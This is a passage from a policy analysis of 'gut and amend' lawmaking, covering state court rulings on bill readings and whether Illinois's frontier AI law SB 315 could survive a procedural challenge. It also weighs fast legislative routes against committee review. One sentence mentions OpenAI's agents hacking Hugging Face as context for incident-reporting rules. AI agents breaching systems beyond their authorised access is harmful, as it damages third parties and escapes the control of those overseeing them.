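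Under the doctrine, judges can still decide whether the text of a law complies with the constitution. A single-subject challenge therefore remains possible, because judges can settle it by reading the law alone.

### A sewage bill in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges followed the enrolled-bill doctrine from 1896 until 1980, when they heard a challenge to an anti-littering law. The law spent public money, so the constitution required 51 votes in the state House, but it received only 48. The judges decided they could not ignore such a plain violation. They now presume that a signed bill is valid, but a challenger can rebut the presumption with "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence".

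That change made it possible to challenge the state's 2018 pension law. Justice Venters (2018) gives the history in *Bevin v. Commonwealth of Kentucky ex rel. Beshear*. A bill to cut the cost of public employees' pensions had stalled after protests. On the 57th day of a 60-day session, a House committee replaced the entire text of Senate Bill 151, eleven pages on local wastewater services, with 291 pages on pensions. Most of the new text came from the stalled bill.

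Senate Bill 151 had already received three readings in the Senate and two in the House. The House read it once more by its old title, "AN ACT relating to the local provision of wastewater services", and passed it 49–46. Members changed the title only after that vote. The Senate accepted the new text the same day, 22–15. According to Louisville Public Media (2018), the bill passed within about six hours.

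Kentucky's constitution requires that every bill "be read at length on three different days in each House". Governor Matt Bevin argued that only the legislature could decide what this meant. The justices unanimously rejected his argument because the requirement comes from the constitution, not from the legislature's own rules. They refused to consider whether members had broken a House rule that amendments must be germane, because each chamber is the final judge of its own rules. Kentucky's courts would therefore not enforce the kind of notice periods and deadlines that many legislatures set for themselves.

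The justices accepted that a chamber can "read" a bill by reading its title, as long as members have the full text at their desks. They thought it would be absurd to read 291 pages aloud three times in each chamber, but equally absurd to count the reading of a title that had "absolutely nothing to do with" the bill. They also studied the debates of the convention that wrote the clause in 1891, and concluded that the clause was meant to give every legislator "a fair opportunity to fully consider" a bill, not merely to tell members what they were voting on.

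The legislature could have lawfully moved almost as quickly, because Kentucky's constitution lets a majority of all members elected to a chamber waive the second and third readings. In the House that takes 51 votes, two more than the pension bill received. Some of the five members who abstained might have supported a waiver, but the leaders avoided a vote they could have lost by replacing the text of an old bill.

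Bevin's side also made the certainty argument, warning in the *Amended Petition* (2018) that the challengers' reading of the constitution would invalidate every bill passed that year, along with older laws such as the state's education reform act. The justices replied that legislators had amended the education bill late but had not changed its subject. Three of the justices thought "at length" meant reading the full text, but even they suggested judges could protect established laws through laches, a doctrine that penalises people who wait too long to sue.

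The justices left the legislature a good deal of freedom. They did not object to committee substitutes in general, and they did not rule on complaints that the bill lacked the actuarial analysis and fiscal note that state statutes required. Bevin still called the ruling "an unprecedented power grab" after he lost, according to Route Fifty's *The Reason Why Kentucky’s Pension Reform Law Was Struck Down* (2018).

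### An emptied welfare bill in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's constitution requires each chamber to consider every bill on three different days. In *Washington v. Dept. of Pub. Welfare*, Justice Todd (2018) applied this clause to House Bill 1261, which began in April 2011 as three pages on the residence of welfare applicants. The House considered it on three days and sent it to the Senate. The legislature then enacted the same provisions through another bill, so House Bill 1261 no longer had a purpose, and it stayed in a Senate committee for 13 months.

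In June 2012 the committee deleted the text and inserted provisions on adoption and on payments to children's legal guardians. A second committee then added sections that ended a cash benefit, created block grants for counties and extended a levy on nursing homes, bringing the bill to 27 pages. The Senate passed it on 29 June. The House passed it 102–91 the next day, and the governor signed it a few hours later.

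This was a closer case than Kentucky's, because both the old and new texts concerned welfare. A lower court had ruled that the House's three days of work in 2011 still counted because everything in the bill related to human services.

The state's Supreme Court disagreed. It allows legislators to amend a bill without starting again if the amendments are germane, meaning that they serve a common purpose with the original provisions. Here the original provisions had already become law elsewhere and were no longer in the bill. The new provisions could not work together with them, so they could not be germane. Todd called the result a "zombie" bill, and the court struck down the whole act.

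This reasoning applies most clearly to bills whose original provisions have all been removed. In a later case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described the 2012 bill as an empty shell and added that its new provisions were not germane to each other either. Legislators who replace the text of an active bill with a different approach to the same problem could probably distinguish their case from that one.

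Three disabled people who had lost the cash benefit, and seven organisations that served people like them, sued in 2012 and won in July 2018. Judges refused to suspend the act during the case, so the benefit was unavailable for almost six years. The legislature abolished the benefit again in 2019.

### Prison statistics and hurricane shelters in Hawaii

Hawaii's case comes closest to the facts of SB 315, because the bill kept a broad title that fitted both the original text and its replacement. Justice Nakayama (2021), in *League of Women Voters of Honolulu v. State*, describes a 2018 bill "Relating to Public Safety" that originally required annual reports on how people fared after leaving prison. After the Senate had read that version three times, a House committee replaced the text with a requirement for hurricane shelters in new state buildings. Following negotiations between the chambers,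 the final version required the state only to consider hurricane resistance when it designed new public schools. The Senate read the hurricane version once, not three times as it had the original.

Seven agencies and organisations had testified on the prison bill, mostly in favour. After the House replaced its text with a measure on hurricane shelters, another committee held a hearing. Only two of the seven submitted testimony, and both asked for the original bill back. Nakayama inferred that many of the others did not know the text had been replaced. Some may have had no view on hurricane shelters, but people who did were unlikely to be following a bill about prisons.

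The state argued that the constitution required each chamber only to read the bill's number and title on three days, and that both had done so. The justices held, three to two, that the readings must "begin anew" if an amendment changes a bill's subject so much that the bill no longer relates to the original. They took their test from a 1914 case about business licences, which asked whether provisions had a "common tie". They found none between prison statistics and hurricane-resistant schools, although both concern public safety.

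The state also pointed out that members must have a bill in its final form for 48 hours before the last vote. The majority replied that the wait was meant to help people who had followed the bill through earlier stages, and nobody can follow a bill whose subject changes along the way. Such a change would also undermine Hawaii's deadline for introducing bills and its mid-session recess, which gives the public time to read them. Chief Justice Recktenwald dissented in *League of Women Voters of Honolulu v. State of Hawaiʻi* (2021), and a circuit judge joined him.

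The Garden Island reported that the ruling voided the hurricane law but otherwise applied to future lawmaking. This is a good answer to the worry about legal certainty, because legislators must stop passing laws this way but people can still rely on older laws that passed in the same way.

### Empty budget bills in California

California's courts have dealt with shell bills in a narrower dispute. Since 2010 the state's constitution has let a simple majority pass the budget and related spending bills with immediate effect, while most other urgent bills need a two-thirds vote. Legislators began listing blank bills in the budget as related bills and filling them in later.

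In 2012, California legislators used a blank bill, Assembly Bill 1499, to move Governor Jerry Brown's tax measure to the top of the November ballot. In *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. Bowen* (2013), a state appeal court held that a bill that is still empty when the budget passes does not qualify for the special treatment given to budget-related bills. The ruling came after the election, too late to change the ballot.

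The decision did not forbid gut and amend. If legislators put a frontier AI law into a blank budget bill after the budget had passed, the law would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately. A simple majority could still pass it, but it would take effect on the ordinary timetable.

### Why Illinois judges do not intervene

Illinois judges once took a position close to Hawaii's. Nakayama quotes a 1968 Illinois Supreme Court ruling that legislators need not repeat the three readings after an amendment germane to the original bill. The ruling implies that they must repeat the readings if the amendment is not germane.

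Two years later, Illinois adopted its present constitution, which requires the presiding officers to sign each bill to certify that it has met the procedural requirements for passage. The courts treat this certificate as conclusive. Because the constitution itself requires the signatures, Illinois judges have a better reason to defer than the justices had in *Field*, where the practice of signing bills rested on custom and the rules of Congress.

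Illinois judges do strike down laws for other faults in their passage. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the state's Supreme Court voided an act under the single-subject rule because it combined, among other things, public notice about sex offenders, a fee on fuel and an exemption that let employers listen to some calls. The judges could see that violation by reading the act, but to find a violation of the readings rule, they would have to look beyond the certificate at how the bill was passed.

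Illinois courts have criticised the legislature for several decades without striking down laws passed this way. In *Geja's Cafe v. Metropolitan Pier and Exposition Authority* (1992), restaurant owners challenged a tax that helped to pay for a convention centre. The court upheld the law but said that legislators had done a poor job of enforcing the readings rule on themselves, and warned that it might reconsider its approach if they did not improve. In *Friends of the Parks v. Chicago Park District* (2003), a case about public money for a football stadium, it repeated the criticism and again upheld the law.

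The readings rule came up again in *Caulkins v. Pritzker*, a challenge to the 2023 assault-weapons law. The challengers claimed, among other things, that putting the law into an insurance bill violated the rule. The trial court rejected that claim but ruled for them on other grounds. The state appealed, but the challengers did not appeal their loss on the readings claim. In August 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law 4–3 and held that it had no power to consider the readings claim.

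*Caulkins* therefore left the doctrine in place, and the court's majority had no reason to defend it. The dissent quoted earlier suggests that at least one justice was willing to look at the bill's history. A future challenger who preserved the claim could ask the court to carry out its 1992 threat, but would have to explain why the certificate provided for in the constitution does not settle the matter.

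### How a challenge to SB 315 would fare

No developer appears to have brought a procedural challenge of this kind against a state's frontier AI law. If one challenged a law passed the same way Illinois passed SB 315, the outcome would differ greatly depending on whether the law of Illinois, Kentucky or Hawaii applied.

**Standing.** The developer would have to show that it has enough at stake to sue, which should be easy in all three states, given the cost of complying. But the companies with the clearest standing may be unwilling to sue, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In Hawaii, an advocacy group could presumably challenge an AI law instead. The state supreme court let the League of Women Voters and Common Cause sue because those groups work to protect the integrity of the legislative process.

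The developer would rely on the readings rule. That argument would be hard to make about the House, where members read the final text on three separate days, so the dispute would concern the Senate.

| Reading | Text before the Senate | Text before the House |
|---|---|---|
| First | Predatory loans, early 2025 | Final AI text, 21 May 2026 |
| Second | Predatory loans, 20 March 2025 | Final AI text, 26 May 2026 |
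| Third | Final AI text, 21 May 2026 | Final AI text, 27 May 2026 |

In Illinois, the state would reply that reading the unchanged title, "AN ACT concerning business", was enough. The developer could also claim that the bill violates the single-subject rule. The certificate would not block that claim, but the claim would probably fail because SB 315 deals only with frontier AI.

The broad title would also help the state in Kentucky. The justices there struck down the pension law because its title concerned sewage, and they wanted a title that "triggers some recognition of the bill's contents". "Business" vaguely describes an AI law. The developer could answer that a senator who heard the title in 2025 had no opportunity to consider an AI law that nobody had written, and that "business" is too vague to express the law's subject, which Kentucky's constitution also requires. But the justices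 confined their ruling to a title with no connection to the law, so SB 315 would have a reasonable chance of surviving.

Hawaii's courts would probably strike it down. "Business" connects loans to AI about as loosely as "public safety" connects prisons to hurricanes. The Senate committee's two votes on AI texts would not help, since a Hawaii committee had also held a hearing on the hurricane text. Hawaii's 48-hour rule, which applies even to germane amendments, would also be a problem because the Senate voted on the day of the last amendment.

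In Illinois, a court challenge would most likely fail because the bill had been certified. Senate President Don Harmon, one of the two officers whose signatures certify a bill, had also introduced SB 315 as a shell.

Courts in Kentucky and Hawaii would accept the bill's published history as evidence, though in Hawaii a challenger must prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is easier to meet when both sides agree on what each chamber read and when. In both states, the lawyers argued mainly about what the constitution meant.

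In Illinois the developer would get no remedy, and the law would stay in force. If the developer won in Kentucky or Hawaii, the court would probably strike down the whole law, including clauses nobody had criticised. The Kentucky case took about eight months from the governor's signature to the final ruling, and the Hawaii case took more than three years. The developer would have to comply during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended the law, so it might pay for an audit before it won.

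Legislators could then pass the same text again. SB 315 passed easily, so they would probably have the votes, and the readings would take only five days. But they would have to reopen a settled agreement, and companies could use the interval to ask for changes. Support for a law can also disappear. Bevin called a special session within days of his pension law being struck down, and legislators went home without replacing it.

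The Senate could have removed most of this risk with little delay. It had an AI text from 11 May and could have given it first and second readings on separate days before the vote on 21 May. Amendments 2, 3 and 4 all dealt with frontier AI, so Hawaii's germaneness test would not have required the readings to start again. Only the 48-hour rule would have delayed the vote, to 23 May.

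## Arguments for and against fast routes for frontier AI rules

In Illinois and in the federal courts, judges will not ask how a bill passed once the presiding officers have certified it. Legislators there have to decide for themselves when a fast route is justified. The case for using one on frontier AI runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures work, so a bill that waits for the next session may come too late.
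2. Committees let a few members or lobbyists stop bills that most legislators would support.
3. When a state copies another state's law, legislators elsewhere have already examined the text.
4. A shortened process therefore costs little.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about copied text, because a law can be timely and popular and still be badly drafted. The claims about speed and committees are about what a legislature gains by taking that risk.

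### Passage times and start dates

Legislatures move slowly compared with AI companies. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and California did not get a frontier AI law, SB 53, until a year later. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and some readers already thought its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow.

But if urgency were the reason for passing a law quickly, its duties should take effect quickly too. New York's row in the table refers to the rewritten RAISE Act.

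| | New text public | Final vote | Days to pass | Duties begin | Days from vote to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 July 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | About 66 | 1 January 2026 | About 110 |
| New York | 6 January 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 64 | 1 January 2027 | 296 |
| Illinois, first duties | 11 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 16 | 1 January 2027 | 219 |
| Illinois, frameworks and audits | 11 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 16 | 1 January 2028 | 584 |

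Illinois passed its law the fastest, but the most demanding parts also have the longest delay before they take effect. If legislators had spent another 30 days on the text and kept the same start dates, companies would still have had 554 days to prepare for audits. The bill had enough support to keep the January 2027 date even if the vote had been delayed until June.

Defenders can reply that companies need time to prepare before audits begin. Latham & Watkins warns that few firms will qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If Illinois had delayed the bill until spring 2027 and kept the same preparation time, the first audits would have begun in 2029. That is a good reason to avoid a year's delay, but not a reason to spend only 16 days on the bill rather than six weeks.

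Federal politics is a better reason to hurry. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit new state duties on developers, so a state with a law already in force would be in a stronger position than one still debating. That might justify finishing in the 2026 session, though here too the legislature could take a few more weeks.

Rapid change in AI can also be a reason for caution. Illinois legislators settled their definition of a critical safety incident less than two months before the Hugging Face breach exposed its gaps. Waiting would not have prevented every gap. But if an AI law is likely to need correcting soon after it passes, being easy to amend matters at least as much as being enacted quickly.

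Speed would matter more for a duty that took effect at once, but none of the three state laws began that way. If a legislature responded to the breach by requiring companies to report every theft of model weights from the day the governor signed the bill, each week saved in passing it would bring the requirement into force a week sooner.

### Committees as a veto

CalMatters (2024) found that legislators had voted down only 25 of 2,403 bills that died in the California legislature's most recent two-year session.

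| How the bill died | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriations committee held it on the suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
| A committee chair never scheduled a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| The author withdrew it | 364 | 15% |
| It had a hearing, but no later committee or floor vote | 274 | 11% |
| Too few members voted | 27 | 1% |
| A majority voted no | 25 | 1% |

Chairs and legislative leaders can stop a bill without giving a reason. City officials in Stanton spent months lobbying for a bill on prostitution-related loitering, but it was pulled before its first policy hearing, and the Speaker's office declined to explain the decision.

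Replacing another bill's text can get a proposal past a committee that is holding it up. In Arizona in 2025, the chair of a Senate committee held up Representative Walt Blackman's bill targeting people who falsely claim to be veterans. She said he had refused to work with her staff on amendments. She had also supported his primary opponent the year before. According to Arizona Capitol Times' *More than 300 striker amendments proposed during legislative session*, the proposal then replaced the text of a bill on liquor stores' records, and the House passed it. In California in 2011, an Assembly committee held up Senate leader Darrell Steinberg's bill requiring insurers to cover treatment for autistic children. He moved the proposal into a bill on restaurant sanitation, which became law.

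The California figures don't show how many of the dead bills had majority support. Some legislators withdrew bills after learning privately that they lacked the votes, and some bills duplicated existing law or were introduced only to make a political point. The political scientist Jeff Harden told CalMatters that shelving bills can also serve constituents' interests, since a legislature has limited time to spend on proposals that don't merit it.

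Fast routes also leave much of this power with the people who already hold it. The Illinois Senate's leaders controlled when SB 315 came out of committee, so an ordinary member with a stuck AI bill could not have used SB 315 as a shell without their help.

Lobbyists also keep their influence when a legislature hurries. The historian Alex Vassar says in KQED's *When Time Runs Short in Sacramento, Proposed Laws Appear in a Flash* that gut and amend is more than a century old and was a favourite of the railroads. In 2025, an Arizona strike-everything amendment would have allowed the company Axon to build a headquarters in Scottsdale despite a ballot initiative calling for a public vote on the zoning.

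The record on frontier AI gives little support to the idea of a committee veto. The Illinois AI panel never voted on SB 3312, but nothing in the public record suggests that a hostile chair was blocking it. Votes of 52–5 and 110–0 suggest that SB 315 could have survived an ordinary hearing. In California, supporters of strong audits did better in committee than in the hurried bargaining that followed. The Assembly's privacy committee voted 10–0 to add yearly audits to SB 53, but the late amendments removed them.

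### Copied text and the audit duty

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said its main provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", according to WAND. This is true of most of the law, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators could have read the arguments about incident reporting in the analyses that California's committee staff wrote in 2025.

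Latham & Watkins describe the yearly audit, by contrast, as "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". Both states' legislatures had considered a yearly audit and removed it before passing their bills, so Illinois could not learn from their laws how an audit would work. If anything, their legislative records were a reason for Illinois to ask more questions. California's committee had wanted audits to start only in 2030. Illinois chose 2028, and its bill history links to no analysis of why two years less would be enough.

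At the Senate committee's hearing on 20 May, Ninia Linero, representing TechNet, raised a related objection that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications, as reported in Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Amendment 2, filed the day before, had partly addressed this by setting requirements for auditors and narrowing what they had to report. But it left each developer to find a competent auditor, with no public list of approved ones. A state that expected a shortage of auditors could have considered a licensing scheme or a later start for smaller companies. The Senate passed the bill the day after Linero testified.

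The audit requirement received some scrutiny in three committee votes on texts that contained it. Its late start date also gives legislators time to fix mistakes. Still, most of the careful written work on AI audits concerned other bills, with different start dates and different rules on what an auditor must check.

Copying can also spread mistakes, because each legislature may assume that another has checked the wording. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, and New York and Illinois share the undefined phrase "large frontier model". Chambers within one legislature can also rely on each other's checking. Using legislative histories from all 50 states, Brown and Garlick (2023) found that chambers with less capacity for policy work tend to divide up the agenda and largely endorse each other's bills. In better-equipped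 legislatures, the second chamber agrees to fewer of the first chamber's bills. A text can therefore pass several votes even though only one group has studied it closely.

### How often legislators replace a bill's text

In *Last-minute 'gut and amend' laws bypass scrutiny in California* (2011), The Sacramento Bee counted 48 bills that California legislators gutted and amended in the last three weeks of that year's session. They sent 22 of the 48, or 46%, to the governor, compared with 35% of bills that went through the normal process. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed about 14% of each group.

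Leaders are more likely to rescue a proposal late in a session if they already expect it to pass, so it would be wrong to conclude that replacing a bill's text improves its chances by 11 percentage points. The similar veto rates are also weak evidence that rushed bills were as good as others, because Brown said he did not treat them differently.

The newspaper's count predates California's 72-hour rule. More recently, Micheli (2025), in *Some Statistics from the 2025 Legislative Session*, counted the available vehicles and found that 390 of the 2,397 bills legislators introduced, about one in six, were spot bills. Many of these will never carry anything controversial.

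Arizona legislators use the procedure more. They proposed over 300 strikers (replace-everything amendments) in 2025. By mid-March 2026 they had proposed 72 and adopted 58, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Hail Mary* (2026), and by 12 April they had proposed 162, according to Arizona Daily Independent's *Arizona Legislature Week In Review* (2026). These totals include strikers that only tidy a bill's wording, so they overstate how often a bill changes its subject.

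Replacing a bill's text is evidently routine in some states, and legislators who do it for AI bills aren't inventing an emergency procedure. But how common the practice is gives little evidence of whether it produces good laws.

### What researchers have measured

The political scientists Curry and Lee tested the common belief that committee work in Congress makes laws more bipartisan. They traced the history of 621 important laws enacted between 1987 and 2016 and built two indexes. One measured how far traditional committees had developed each bill, and the other measured how far members had considered it under open floor procedures. They then compared these scores with whether the final vote split along party lines.

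One study found almost no relationship between committee work and party-line voting. Closed floor procedures were only loosely associated with more partisan votes. Of the laws that passed under the most unorthodox floor procedures, 56% in the House and 52% in the Senate passed on a party vote, so nearly half had considerable support from both parties.

Curry and Lee also interviewed long-serving members and staff about why leaders avoid committees. The interviewees said private talks let negotiators make offers without opponents leaking them, and let leaders combine policies from several committees' jurisdictions in one deal. One staff member thought a deal needed "back-room discussions outside the view of the lobbyists". The preemption talks of 2026 fit the second reason, since the White House was offering to exchange an AI provision for online safety rules.

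This research weakens the claim that regular procedure produces consensus. It doesn't test whether committees catch drafting errors, improve definitions or estimate costs, the tasks that matter most for a law like SB 315. The sample also includes only enacted laws, so it can't show how many bad bills committees stopped. Frontier AI bills have passed state legislatures almost unanimously, so committees didn't need to resolve party conflict.

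In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) studied what they call "hitchhiker" bills, which become law as provisions of other bills. Counting only bills enacted under their own numbers misses these and makes many members of Congress appear to achieve little. They used machine learning to find hitchhikers and credited them to their original sponsors. They found that more Senate bills become law inside House laws than on their own. Counting hitchhikers also made lawmaking look less partisan and less dominated by senior members.

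The study therefore supports using vehicles as a way for ordinary members to get proposals enacted. However, a hitchhiker starts as a separate bill that outsiders can find and a committee may already have examined, unlike text that first appears in a final deal. Casas and colleagues note in *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that they had not yet counted bills enacted only in part, or bills that hitchhiked in a later Congress. SB 315, which appears to combine parts of two earlier Illinois bills, is much like the partial cases they left out.

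The way a law is passed can also affect how people see it. *Congressional Processes and Public Approval of New Laws* reports a survey experiment in which some respondents read only about a law, while others also read about the hardball tactics used to pass it. The second group approved of the law less, and the drop was largest among partisans who were already likely to dislike it. A frontier AI law needs to survive changes of government and attempts at preemption, so giving its opponents another complaint is a drawback even if the text is sound.

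Probably the best argument that a fast route may sacrifice little scrutiny is that ordinary review is often limited. CalMatters (2025) found that in 2025 legislators and advocates spent an average of 32 minutes publicly discussing each of the 1,657 California bills that had a hearing. But that average includes many minor bills and leaves out staff analyses, letters and private meetings. For a novel audit duty, even a half-hour hearing with a written analysis would have been useful.

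### California's privacy law of 2018

The California Consumer Privacy Act shows what can happen after a legislature passes a complicated technology law in a week. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had reportedly spent more than $3 million gathering signatures to put a privacy initiative on the November 2018 ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day for withdrawals. The legislature could not move this deadline by its own vote, as it can with most end-of-session deadlines.

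Legislators used Assembly Bill 375 (AB 375). In 2017 it had been a bill on the privacy of people's broadband use, according to Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's *Legislation to Establish Internet Privacy Rules in California Clears Two Policy Committees* (2017). It had then sat on the Senate's inactive file for nine months. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) records the rest:

- On 21 June 2018 the Senate revived the bill and amended it.
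- On 25 June the Senate amended it again and sent it back to the Judiciary Committee.
- On 26 June the committee approved it 5–0, with two members not voting.
- On 28 June the Senate passed it 36–0. The Assembly suspended two of its rules by 54 votes to 22, one of which would have made it wait until 30 June, and agreed to the Senate's text 73–0. Governor Brown signed the bill that day.

The replacement text still concerned privacy, so this was a smaller change of subject than the one from lending to AI. The committee hearing also put serious objections on the record. According to *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill* (Bollag, 2018), the committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson, voted for the bill but thought it had an "enormous" number of problems that legislators would have to fix before it took effect in 2020. The bill's author, Ed Chau, said he disliked the rushed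 process.

Technology companies disliked it too. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week* (2018) reported that the Internet Association, which lobbied for them, complained of an "unprecedented lack of debate" but did not try to block the bill because it thought the initiative was worse. The companies still influenced the text. Bollag reports that late on the Sunday before the hearing, negotiators narrowed companies' liability for data breaches. After a coalition funded by large technology companies attacked changes that Mactaggart had suggested, legislators dropped those changes.

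Repairs to the California Consumer Privacy Act began within weeks, when Senator Bill Dodd introduced Senate Bill 1121 on 6 August, mainly to fix typographical errors. By the time the legislature passed it on 31 August, the bill also made substantive changes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Amendments to California Consumer Privacy Act Head to Governor’s Desk* (2018) describes. The bill exempted more health and financial data, cut the maximum fine for unintentional violations to $2,500 and removed a requirement that people notify the attorney general before suing over a breach. It also gave the attorney general until July 2020 to write some of the regulations. Companies still had to comply from January 2020, so they could be bound by the law for months before learning how the state wanted them to follow it.

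The attorney general had complained of five "unworkable obligations and serious operational challenges" for his office. Legislators fixed three. They kept his duty to advise any business that asked how to comply, which he regarded as free legal advice to private companies, and did not let consumers sue over violations other than data breaches. Legislators amended the law again in 2019. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a second initiative backed by Mactaggart, which rewrote much of the law.

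Defenders of fast routes can fairly point out that the law survived. It might not have passed without the ballot deadline, and it took effect 552 days after the vote, which gave the legislature time to correct it. A long wait before the duties begin helps a legislature that intends to pass a text and repair it later.

The drawback is that a repair bill can reopen negotiations over the whole law. Dodd's bill began as a fix for typing errors, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for far broader changes. The coalition mostly failed in 2018, but consumer privacy advocates had to defend the law only two months after both chambers had passed it with no votes against. Anyone who tries to correct the wrong section number in SB 315 could face similar demands to weaken its audits.

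### Colorado's delay of its AI Act

A legislature can postpone duties as quickly as it can impose them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, rather than frontier AI. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators began trying to revise it almost as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. They failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session, so the act was among the subjects when Polis called a special session that August.

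In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon describes supporters of four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists meeting in Denver for about a week. One side tried to add joint liability for developers and the companies that use their systems, and another tried to remove most of the act, but both failed. The bill that passed, SB 25B-004, kept the title "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but its final version only moved the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

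Colorado's legislature took five days to pass SB 25B-004, which delayed the state's AI Act. According to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), a senator introduced the bill on 21 August, and the Senate's business and technology committee amended it the same day. Both chambers' appropriations committees also considered it, and the House passed it on 26 August. Legislative staff wrote five fiscal notes before the final vote, whereas the history of SB 315 lists none. National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025) reports that the House first voted for a delay until October, then settled for June and passed the bill 48–14.

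The fast procedure was reasonable for this bill. Members can understand a new date in five minutes, so a short bill that changes one needs much less review than a 30-page law. Legislators also faced a deadline, because the regular session would not begin until January 2026, which would have left only a few weeks to change the act before it took effect.

The delay nevertheless mattered more than its length suggests, because the 2024 act was repealed without ever applying to anyone (Morrison Foerster, 2026). On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a law that replaced it with narrower rules, starting in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law's duties to tell consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information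 Center, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Without the five-month delay, companies would have had to comply from February, and repealing the act in May would have taken away protections that people already had. That is usually harder than cancelling protections that have not yet taken effect. The federal lawsuit and the industry's opposition might have led to a repeal anyway, so the delay was probably only one of several causes.

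The 584-day wait before the first audits in Illinois carries the same danger. It gives legislators time to improve the audit clause, but it also gives opponents time to ask for a postponement, and perhaps another. People who defend fast routes because they want stronger AI rules should expect opponents to use them too. Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act and the failed federal moratorium show that pressure can also come from governors and Congress.

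### A guaranteed hearing

A legislature could require a committee hearing on any bill whose text has changed substantially. According to the California Globe, California's Assembly Rule 77.2 and Senate Rule 29.10 already call for a policy committee to hear such bills, which is why committees there schedule extra hearings at the end of a session.

The rules have had some effect. AB 375 went to the Judiciary Committee the day after its last amendment. In August 2018, legislators tried to change the new privacy law through two other bills, AB 1680 and SB 456. Each was sent back to a Rules Committee under these provisions and died there, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1680* (2018) and *CA SB456* (2018).

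But a required hearing can be nearly worthless if the rule doesn't also require advance notice. In 2011, the California Assembly's elections committee announced a hearing on Senate Bill 202 less than two hours beforehand and spent 13 minutes on it. The day-old text moved ballot initiatives to elections with higher Democratic turnout. Ted Lieu, then a state senator and now the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, told colleagues that "the lack of process in this bill is inexcusable", but voted for it. Because hearing requirements like these are chamber rules, legislators can also avoid them, as they did with the August 2026 text of SB 813.

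Colorado's constitutional hearing requirement came from an initiative called GAVEL, for "Give A Vote to Every Legislator". The political scientist Peverill Squire told CalMatters that the requirement makes the legislature less efficient, and he doubted that it adds much transparency, since legislators have many other ways to avoid a thorough debate. A narrower rule that applied only to replacement texts would take less time. It could require two working days' notice and a short staff analysis, and send the bill to the committee that normally handles the new subject. For SB 315, such a rule would have given the AI and Social Media panel a reason to examine the audits.

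### A minimum time in print

According to Heidorn's *California Common Cause Discourages “Gut-and-Amends” in the Last Days of Session*, California Common Cause, an open-government group, once proposed a five-day wait for gut-and-amend bills. Voters later approved a 72-hour wait for all bills. A wait gives sponsors as well as readers time to reconsider. Three days before the scheduled end of the 2025 session, Senator Lena Gonzalez introduced a bill to limit a Los Angeles property tax. She dropped it a day later, explaining to CalMatters (2025), "We wanted to do more due diligence."

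A five-day rule would have delayed the passage of SB 315 in Illinois by only one day. Edly-Allen filed the last amendment on 21 May, so the Senate could have voted on 26 May, and the House could have held its three readings on 26, 27 and 28 May. The bill would still have met the constitutional deadline of 31 May, although the Senate would have had to extend its own deadline of 22 May. Every senator would have had five days to read a text that they actually received on the day of the vote.

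A waiting period does not by itself make anyone read the bill or estimate its costs. It works better alongside a hearing, and it needs an exception for true emergencies. After the Senate amended AB 375 on 25 June, Mactaggart's deadline did not allow a longer wait.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

An expiry date would make legislators vote again to keep a law they had passed in a hurry. For Illinois, it would make most sense to put one only on the audit clause, since the rest of the law closely resembles laws in other states. The date would have to be late enough for legislators to have evidence to review. If the clause expired at the end of 2031, they could study reports from three full years before deciding whether to renew it.

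Opponents of an expiring duty only have to prevent a vote on renewal to end it. Many California bills die without a vote, so supporters of audits would have reason to worry. Auditors might also hesitate to hire specialists for a market that could disappear. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act could also prevent Illinois from renewing an expired audit duty, because a renewal could count as a "new substantive obligation". Trahan's November outline would reduce this risk by letting states keep and pass more protective laws.

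Scheduled review avoids that problem because the duty to review continues unless legislators change it. A 2026 Colorado law requires a review of state agency rules every five years, according to ColoradoBiz's *Colorado signs AI and regulatory reform bills to boost business climate* (2026). Five years would be too long for definitions of AI incidents, some of which looked outdated within a year. SB 315 left out the review of definitions that SB 3312 had proposed.

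A useful review in Illinois would take place in the spring session of 2027, before the first audits. The AI panel could ask auditors whether they can do the work, ask the emergency agency what it will cost, and publish a written analysis of Amendment 2's changes. Legislators would have about seven months after the session to publicise any corrections before the duties begin. A hearing might encourage companies to seek another delay, as in Colorado, but they can do that anyway.
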